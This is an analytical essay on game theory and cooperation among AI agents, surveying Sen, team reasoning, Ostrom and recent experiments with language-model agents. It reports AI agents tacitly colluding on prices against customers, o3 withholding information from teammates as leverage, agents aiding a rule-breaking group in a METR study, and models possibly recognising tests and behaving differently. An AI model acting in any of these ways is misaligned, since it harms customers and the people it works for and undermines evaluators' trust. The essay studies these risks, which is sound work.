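The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that some motives don't belong in a preference ranking. He distinguished sympathy from commitment in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay. Your concern about torture is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

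The share *a* models sympathy, since the other player's points make a player better off. A committed player may cooperate even though defecting would improve their own welfare in every way they care about. According to Lehtinen, Binmore would include both sympathy and commitment in the payoffs.

Giving a committed player a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting is enough to predict her choice, but it makes the matrix misleading as a measure of how well the players did. If she cooperates and her partner defects, the matrix shows her doing better than if she had defected too, even though she made a sacrifice.

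Sen also suggested that people can act as if they had a different ranking from their own. Suppose two players prefer the outcomes in the usual order of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but both follow a moral rule that treats mutual cooperation as best. They each get 3 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual defection. According to Peacock's *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, Sen stresses that such players do better by their "true" preferences when they act on the moral rule. Explaining this takes two rankings, one for how the players act and one for how well they do.

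In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen goes further, saying that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. Hausman's definition suggests, however, that if a rule matters enough to someone to decide what they do, it is one of the things they care about and so already counts towards their preferences. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "preference", but one ranking still can't serve both purposes in the example.

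### "What should we do?"

Some of the best evidence that a matrix is incomplete comes from a game with no conflict in it. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | Column chooses High | Column chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

High is obviously the right choice, but this is hard to derive from the payoffs. Row should choose High if Column will choose High, and Low if Column will choose Low, and the same holds for Column. Both pairs of matching choices are Nash equilibria, and best-reply reasoning doesn't select between them.

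Caring about the other player doesn't help either. If each player adds a share *a* of the other's points to their own, the payoffs of 2 become 2(1 + *a*) and the payoffs of 1 become 1 + *a*. Low is still the best reply to Low, even if each player cares about the other as much as about themselves.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold have developed a theory of team reasoning to explain what people do here. A player can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?", look for the best combination of moves, and do their part in it. That means choosing High in Hi-Lo and, if the team's aim is the highest total, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Brown (2019), in *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, makes a related criticism, that reasoning about best replies is one-sided and misses how the players depend on each other.

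A team reasoner compares the players' joint choices rather than only their own, so a change in the payoffs can't fully represent team reasoning. Team reasoning could also explain Shafir and Tversky's results, since two players can see themselves as deciding together while neither move is known, but not once one of them knows what the other has done. Shafir and Tversky's own explanation was that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence the other player's.

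Unless the theory of team reasoning predicts when people will think as a team, it can explain any move after the fact, just as adjustable payoffs can. Bacharach suggested that some games prompt team reasoning by making the players' common interest obvious, which experimenters can at least test.

### Descriptions and norms

Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc argue that people care about how an act is described as well as its outcome, and call these language-based preferences. Capraro and Andrea Vanzo tested this in 2019 with a game in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no move. People were less likely to take the money when the selfish option was labelled as stealing. The label can't have worked by changing what they expected the other person to do, as a game's name can in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

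A matrix can include such a preference. Suppose the word "betray" makes defecting feel k points worse. With points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is then worth 5 − k against a cooperator and 1 − k against a defector, while cooperating is worth 3 and 0. Cooperating becomes dominant when k is above 2. But if the experimenter calls the same move "Option B", k may be zero and the dilemma returns. Filling in the matrix therefore requires finding out which words matter and by how much, as well as knowing the points.

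People may also follow a norm without weighing outcomes. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen call this the logic of appropriateness. A person following it asks what kind of situation they are in and what someone like them should do.

When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma, a herding people in Kenya, her assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections to pay for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously even though the experiment, unlike a real harambee, had no penalties for free riders.

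Binmore cites this case to argue against attributing a taste for generosity to the Orma. He thinks they were following a norm that suits the repeated game of village life. This explanation is plausible, but it means that even Binmore, who defends the matrix, sometimes explains cooperation by a game other than the one the players were given.

Experience should help to separate a taste for generosity from a norm of this kind, because the taste should last, while a habit from another game should fade if it isn't rewarded. Binmore reports that about 90% of people in public goods experiments end up free riding after playing repeatedly against new opponents. That counts against a strong, stable taste for giving in most people. It is weaker evidence for Binmore's explanation, because disappointed conditional cooperators would also stop giving.

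### Changing the rules

The prisoners in the story can't change the prosecutor's offer, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom pointed out in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often can change their situation. One of her cases was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where boats had been fighting over the best spots. The fishermen listed the spots and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one spot east, and after January they moved west, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. A fisherman whose turn it was at a good spot had good reason to be there and to chase off anyone else, so the rule was easy to enforce.

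A game theorist can model this by adding an earlier stage in which the players choose the rules. CoopEval did so by letting language models propose contracts and vote on them. A matrix with two moves has no such stage, so a researcher who uses one may conclude that only kindness or outside enforcement could produce cooperation.

People can also make rules without commitment in Sen's sense. *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality* reads Ostrom as assuming that people pursue their own goals, though their welfare can depend on more than what they consume.

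### Numbers in a prompt

Laboratory experimenters usually convert a person's points into money, but a language model gets nothing from the points in its prompt. These points are closer to Kelley and Thibaut's given matrix than to utilities, though even the given matrix describes outcomes that affect the player. Telling the model to maximise its points can make them its goal, to the extent that it follows instructions. Without that instruction, the numbers are only part of the description.

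Binmore's defence applies to a model only if the model's choices are consistent enough for it to have a utility. A researcher could check this in the way Binmore recommends, by asking the model to make two simple choices. The first is between 3 points for each player and 5 for itself with none for the other player. The second is between 1 point for each player and 5 for the other player with none for itself.

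| Choices | Implied share *a* | Prediction for the one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for itself; 1 each | Below 1/4 | Defect |
| 5 for itself; 5 for the other | Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Depends on what it expects |
| 3 each; 5 for the other | Above 2/3 | Cooperate |

A model that chose 3 each and then 1 each would not fit any value of *a*, although it might prefer equal outcomes. If a model's answers predicted its moves in the game under several wordings, it would make sense to say that the model has payoffs of its own. Otherwise, the claim that it was "playing another game" would mean little.

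All five models tested by Han and colleagues played differently when only the units changed. Claude Sonnet 4 defected in a one-shot game but cooperated in the last round of a repeated game with the same payoffs. A more complicated utility function could fit either result, but the model's other choices would have to support each added motive.

### When helping costs nothing

Agents can also fail to cooperate when there is no dilemma. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a language model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. An agent earned $10,000 for each finished task it submitted.

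Sending information was free and the sender kept a copy, so answering a request did not directly affect an agent's own revenue. In social-dilemma terms, T equals R and P equals S, so there is neither greed nor fear. The cost of helping, c, is zero, which makes the threshold c/b zero, so even slight concern for the other agents is a reason to help. The prompt also instructed the agents to cooperate and to maximise the company's total revenue.

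The best policy is to ask for everything you need, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks on average, and the table shows the models' results as a percentage of that. To find out what was going wrong, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which a program made all the requests, or answered all of them, on the agents' behalf.

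| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model. But o3 reached 95% when a program answered the requests, so it was capable of asking for information and submitting tasks. In normal play it answered only about 60% of requests. A task needs four pieces, and if each arrived independently with a probability of 60%, all four would arrive only 13% of the time.

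The agents also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may not be the cause of a model's actions, but o3's notes are consistent with what it did.

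Withholding explains only part of o3's score. In normal play, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, which reduced its own revenue. The case against o3-mini is even weaker, since it answered 95% of requests in normal play and almost never wrote about leverage. When a program made the requests, o3-mini answered 77% of them and submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have finished. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate, but o3-mini may just have struggled to handle so many messages.

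o3 withheld information even though it had nothing to lose by sharing it. Its notes suggest that it treated the company as a market, where nobody gives anything away without getting something in return. If so, it did the reverse of what the Orma did, applying a familiar norm of trading to a situation that called for sharing. It might instead have been trying to outscore the other agents, since the prompt listed every agent's revenue, but hiding the list, along with some other information, raised its output only from 34 tasks to 42, a difference within the margin of error.

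Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. This could mean that o3 was acting to increase its own revenue despite its instructions, or that the bonus made it clearer that sending was part of the job. Spelling out the best policy, with no bonus, raised its output to 63 tasks. GPT-5 mini gained more from the explicit policy, which doubled its output, than from the bonus.

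Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, but eight models, all from 2025, are too few to establish that. More usefully, the study shows that a designer who had checked only the payoffs would have found no dilemma to fix and would have expected all these teams to share.

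## Who is harmed when AI agents cooperate?

A payoff matrix also leaves out everyone who isn't playing. Cooperation that helps the players may harm these outsiders. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prisoners cooperate by staying silent, and the prosecutor loses. If the prisoners are guilty, the public may prefer that both defect.

### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two kiosks sell coffee that costs them €1 a cup to make, and each charges either €2 or €3. Of 100 possible customers, 60 would pay up to €4 for a cup and the other 40 up to €2.50. If the prices are the same, the kiosks share the customers equally. If they differ, everyone goes to the cheaper kiosk except ten of the customers willing to pay €4, who stay with the more expensive one out of habit.

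The table shows each side's gain in euros. The customers' gain is what the coffee is worth to them minus what they pay.

| Prices | First kiosk | Second kiosk | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge €3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| First charges €3, second €2 | 20 | 90 | 130 | 240 |
| Both charge €2 | 50 | 50 | 140 | 240 |

The kiosks face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging €3 is cooperation. They earn the most together when both charge €3, but this is the worst outcome for kiosks and customers combined. When both charge €3 instead of €2, the kiosks gain €20 and the customers lose €80. The €60 difference is the value lost because customers buy 40 fewer cups.

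Remedies that help players escape a dilemma also work here, but at the customers' expense. Repetition can sustain the high price if the chance of another round is at least (90 − 60) / (90 − 50), or 75%. A contract would make €3 the dominant choice if it required a kiosk that undercuts its rival to pay the rival more than €30. Such a contract would count as a success in CoopEval, but competition authorities would call it price-fixing.

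### Algorithms that learned to charge more

Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it would be hard to apply to programs that learned to do this by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to do this.

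They had two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round both programs chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the round before. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium of a single round, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which gives the sellers the highest joint profit, was about 1.92. The researchers measured how far the average profit π had risen from its competitive level πᴺ towards its monopoly level πᴹ:

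Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

In the main version, Δ averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program then cut its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases, both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The program that undercut lost money by doing so in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which can't retaliate, charged close to the competitive price.

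Q-learners had trouble cooperating with each other in the earlier experiments, but these Q-learners trained for far more rounds. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices started to rise much sooner.

### Had they learned to punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found similarly high prices, and a single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs. But they dispute that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

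When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 94% of pairs, much as it did after being undercut. Because 89% of pairs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, their recovery after an undercut is weak evidence of forgiveness.

Undercutting is also profitable if a seller does it well. Calvano and colleagues had tested a single price cut, after which the program went back to its usual strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed strategy, and it raised profits by 17.5% on average. At least one program could gain in every pair but one. The programs had stopped experimenting before learning that they could earn more this way. The sellers simulated in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also never learn the value of undercutting.

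Calvano and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. In later work they called collusion "genuine" if the threat of punishment sustains it, and "spurious" if the sellers have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They counted their own result as genuine because the programs retaliated and because prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices, even an increase, can also be part of an equilibrium. But the 17.5% gain is hard to reconcile with fully genuine collusion. The programs' retaliation seems to deter a clumsy undercut but not a well-planned one. The gain was smaller, at 10.4%, in five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.

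Customers pay the same high prices under either explanation, but what might protect them depends on which one is right. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave trained programs new partners without letting them learn further, the rise in price above the competitive level shrank by 80%. A new competitor might therefore break up this kind of collusion, at least for a while. In the original study, rematched programs that were allowed to keep learning recovered part of their high profits over tens of thousands of rounds.

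Other learning algorithms may be less of a problem. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven of them in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need years of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in much the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its seller's long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude, and could communicate only through its prices. It saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and notes it had written for itself.

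Both prompts tested led to prices above the competitive level. The first, which repeated that profit was the main goal, led to profits close to monopoly level. The second, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices, averaging 1.69. When an agent with the first prompt competed against an agent with the second, the agent with the second charged less and earned more.

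The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, but when they did, they almost always wrote about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affected prices by going back to an earlier round and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

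In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price, so the problem had persisted through two years of progress in language models.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that would undermine collusion. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over different lengths of time.

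| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

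Differences between sellers often weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also suggests that mixing different language models doesn't reliably prevent collusion, so customers aren't necessarily protected when sellers buy their models from different developers.

The effect of patience matches what the theory of repeated games predicts, but it may depend on how the prompt describes patience. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices stayed almost the same, at 1.69. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

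How a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents sustained high prices when they saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from a summary and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. An authority that examined only the model and its prompt would miss these differences in setup.

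Models can also collude without matching each other's prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers with several products divided the market between them. Most of these experiments don't let the agents talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that did, run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. The language models used the opportunity to collude.

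There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if all the local competitors used them. This is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but it doesn't show how any collusion came about.

### Would a cooperative model also collude?

There is good reason to expect models trained to cooperate to collude on prices, because the pricing game has the same order of payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that starts with a high price, keeps to it while its rival does and retaliates against undercutting has learned what researchers usually hope to teach. Training methods that reward cooperation usually count only the players' points, so they don't penalize the model for harming customers.

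What a model cares about could make the difference. In the coffee example, suppose a kiosk's agent adds a share *a* of the other kiosk's profit to its own. Charging €3 is better against a rival that also charges €3 when

60 + 60a > 90 + 20a,

which is true when *a* is above 0.75. The threshold against a rival that charges €2 is the same, so for a sufficiently kind agent the high price is dominant. Now suppose the agent gives the customers' gains the same weight *a*. Against a rival that charges €3, the high price is worth 60 + 120a and the low price 90 + 150a. Against a rival that charges €2, they are worth 20 + 220a and 50 + 190a. The low price is better in both cases for any *a* below 1. So kindness towards the other player alone leads to collusion, while kindness towards everyone affected prevents it.

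The evidence that models which cooperate in dilemmas also tend to collude on prices is indirect. Many models cooperate in repeated dilemmas and defect in one-shot ones, and the patient agents that Keppo and colleagues tested kept prices high while the short-sighted ones competed. GPT-5.2 began almost every repeated game against people by cooperating, and it also set high prices, but a single model can't establish a correlation. Researchers could test whether cooperative training causes collusion by training one copy of a model to cooperate in dilemmas and another to maximise its own points, then comparing the prices they set.

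Selecting agents by profit could produce collusion even if training doesn't. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised agents' prompts to increase profit. The revised prompts made collusion more stable, and the collusion carried over to markets with different demand. A business that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could end up with a colluding agent without intending to.

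Asking the model about collusion would not be much of a safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Clear instructions may work better, since GPT-5 mini responded to prompts against collusion in a test by Keppo and colleagues.

The outsiders harmed when AI agents cooperate aren't always customers. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a research plan, warns that agents able to bargain with each other could make deals that harm everyone else. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to help a group of agents that was breaking the rules of its test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

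### When cooperation costs too much

More cooperation can even leave the players themselves worse off, because enforcing it uses up some of their points. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) modelled 50 players who play the Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to imitate whoever is doing better. The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1. In one version, some players cooperated and then gave up 1 point to punish anyone who had defected against them.

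Suppose the punishment takes 3 points from the defector. A punisher who meets a defector ends with −1 − 1 = −2, and the defector ends with 2 − 3 = −1. Together they lose 3 points, whereas two defectors would end with 0. Punishment benefits the group only if it prevents enough defection to make up for these losses.

In the simulations, punishment usually produced more cooperation than letting players give up points to reward cooperators, but rewards usually produced a higher total payoff. Making punishment harsher without taking more points from the punisher tended to lower the total. The higher payoff from rewards is partly a result of the simulations' design. If a reward takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient, players create points by rewarding each other, even if they would have cooperated anyway.

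The same problem arises when an outside institution does the punishing. In one case, the institution took 3 points from defectors for each point it spent. The total payoff, after subtracting the institution's spending, was highest when about 80% of players cooperated. Harsher punishment could bring cooperation close to 100%, but the gains from the extra cooperation were smaller than the losses from the extra punishment.

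These totals include only the players and the institution. If the players were sellers, a full total would also include their customers, and the best level of cooperation could then be zero. In the coffee example, the total including customers is €60 lower when both kiosks cooperate, even though the kiosks spend nothing on enforcement.

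## Do results in games predict behaviour in realistic settings?

A café owner choosing an AI agent wants to know how it will treat the café's coffee supplier. Testing the agent on the Prisoner's Dilemma takes a few minutes, but the result is useful only if agents that cooperate in the game also tend to cooperate in business.

Some AI safety researchers argue that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to help, partly because the games leave out too much. The café's agent has to find out what arrived, judge whether a complaint is fair and write to the roaster, while a player in the game picks one of two moves from a table. Models' choices also depend heavily on context, and rewording a game can change them even when the payoffs stay the same. Their training data also includes a great deal of writing about the most famous games.

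A model may also cooperate only because it fails to notice that it could gain by defecting. Its moves would look the same as those of a model that noticed and chose to cooperate anyway. A developer who mistakes the first kind of model for the second may be unpleasantly surprised when a more capable successor defects. This is somewhat less of a concern now that models have improved. GPT-5, for instance, cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in the tenth to gain extra points.

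Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A payoff matrix is easy to recognise as a test, since people rarely send one to an agent doing ordinary work.

### What simple games are good for

The main argument for simple games is that they let researchers isolate causes. An experimenter can change the chance of another round, keep everything else the same and see whether the model plays differently. Game theory also gives a prediction to compare the result with, and researchers can run the same test on every new model.

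Doubts about whether games predict behavior apply to people as well as AI. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) notes that researchers question how well economic games match what people do outside the laboratory. In the dictator game, where one player divides money and the other has no say, people become less generous when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player.

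In complicated tests, such as the best-known one in which language models share a resource, it is harder to tell whether a model was unwilling to cooperate or couldn't work out how.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, all five privately choose how much to catch. They then see each other's catches and can discuss them. If less than 5 tons of fish are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months.

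If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2.

The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 per agent, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

Suppose four of the five agents in GovSim keep to 10 tons a month. The fifth could take the remaining 60 at once, but it would earn as much in six months by also keeping to 10, and twice as much in twelve. A selfish agent that trusts the others should therefore hold back until near the end, but one that expects them to empty the lake has no reason to. So we can't tell whether agents are kind or greedy just from whether they preserve the lake.

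Piatti and colleagues also used two other stories with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. They ran each of the three stories five times per model. The survival rate is the share of a model's 15 runs that lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
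| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

These models are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Most of the weaker models took everything in the first month, which was bad for them as well as for the group. Talking reduced overuse by 21%.

Cooperation was also easily disrupted. In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months, then added a newcomer that sought only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest from 66 to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others talked to it.

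### "What if everybody did that?"

Universalization is moral reasoning based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When Piatti and colleagues added a prompt based on it, the resource lasted significantly longer.

Besides raising a moral question, however, the prompt told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, so the agent no longer had to calculate the limit (the wording is given in Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*). *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this hint out of its own GovSim tests for that reason, and also removes the discussion between rounds.

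Two replications suggest that the missing calculation was a large part of the problem. In the fishing version, Curvo and colleagues found that large models could avoid depleting the lake with or without the hint, while small ones failed without it. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025), van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt and found that older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

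van Erven and colleagues also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. This looks like the opposite of the finding that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), they free-ride more even in a game that lets players pay to punish each other, and tend to opt out of the punishing. The results are compatible if reasoning makes a model better at pursuing its own long-run harvest. In GovSim, this often means leaving fish in the lake. In a public goods game, it can mean letting others pay.

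So the café owner can't tell from a good GovSim score whether an agent would cheat when cheating is advantageous. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that evaluators should specify the environment an agent will work in, and not treat cooperation as a stable property of the model. An agent's partners can also affect its behaviour. When Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 could lead GPT-4o-mini to behave more like DeepSeek-V3.

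### Cooperating with strangers

A model that plays only copies of itself doesn't have to deal with unfamiliar behaviour. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in late 2024 that tested agents on new partners and new situations. Final agents were submitted by 25 teams.

Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which could give the agent a memory, do calculations or guide its reasoning. Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determined the results.

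There were five kinds of situation:

- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub.
- Contestants on a reality show play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with time to talk in between.

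The teams could practise on public versions of these situations, but the final scores came from 14 scenarios they hadn't seen. Copies of a team's agent were the majority in some scenarios, while in others the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with unfamiliar agents.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0, the worst possible score, to 1, the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

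Some of this poor performance may come from the small model, which sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to those. The contest is therefore weak evidence about how well current models can cooperate, but it shows how much a result can depend on the test. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last of six, behind the baseline agent, in the final, where the leading agents played each other.

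### High-stakes stories

GovSim and the Concordia contest are richer than a payoff matrix, but most of their situations are far from anything a company would use an agent for. *GT-HarmBench* starts from a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 that involve several parties with their own aims, turn them into stories with the structure of a particular game, and discard the weak ones. This left 1,535.

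In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two defence ministers must each decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development. A model recommends a move for each side separately. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up development.

The next table shows how often a model's two answers gave the best total outcome for the players. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In the coordination game, they only need to match.

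| Game | Stories | Average of 15 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50%, 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | almost 100% | 96%, 100% |

The average over all the stories was 61%. A failure doesn't always mean that the model chose selfishly on both sides. For example, if a model recommends cooperation 70% of the time on each side, and the two answers are independent, both will be cooperative only 49% of the time.

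The stories have more realistic stakes than a matrix, but the model's task is no more realistic. The model gives one piece of advice and cannot investigate, negotiate or see the consequences. The score also counts only outcomes for the two players. In many of the stories the public benefits if both cooperate, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model would refuse to fix prices.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence or two to each story to improve outcomes. Across six models, a message from a trusted mediator raised the baseline of 62% by 31 percentage points, while a contract raised it by only 3. In CoopEval, by contrast, contracts did slightly better than mediation.

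The two studies use "contract" and "mediator" to mean different things. The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested changed the payoffs, while the contract in *GT-HarmBench* only tells the model that the other player has committed to the cooperative move. Defection is then still the better reply in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and driving straight ahead becomes the better reply in Chicken. Because both players in Chicken are told that the other has committed to swerving, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. The mediator in *GT-HarmBench* only recommends the cooperative move to the model in private, so its success may show only that models follow expert advice.

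### Did the models know it was a test?

*GT-HarmBench* used another model to check 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten of the models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in nine samples, or 0.34%.

This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models. The check also tested for a change in behaviour, so a model that treated every story as fiction and answered as usual would have passed.

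A stronger check would give the same model the same dilemma twice, once within a long, ordinary task, such as handling a week of café orders, and once labelled as a test. If the model cooperated much more under the label, test results would overstate how cooperative it is at work.

### Does the matrix predict the story?

The most direct test would be to measure the same models in a matrix game and in a realistic task, then calculate the correlation. A brief search found no study that reports one. The closest comparison is in *GT-HarmBench*, which gave 14 of the models it tested the same games both as stories and as bare matrices with moves called A and B. The paper reports how much each model's score changed, which is enough to work out both scores. The table shows seven of the models.

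| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: story | Prisoner's Dilemma: matrix | Chicken: story | Chicken: matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 0% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% |

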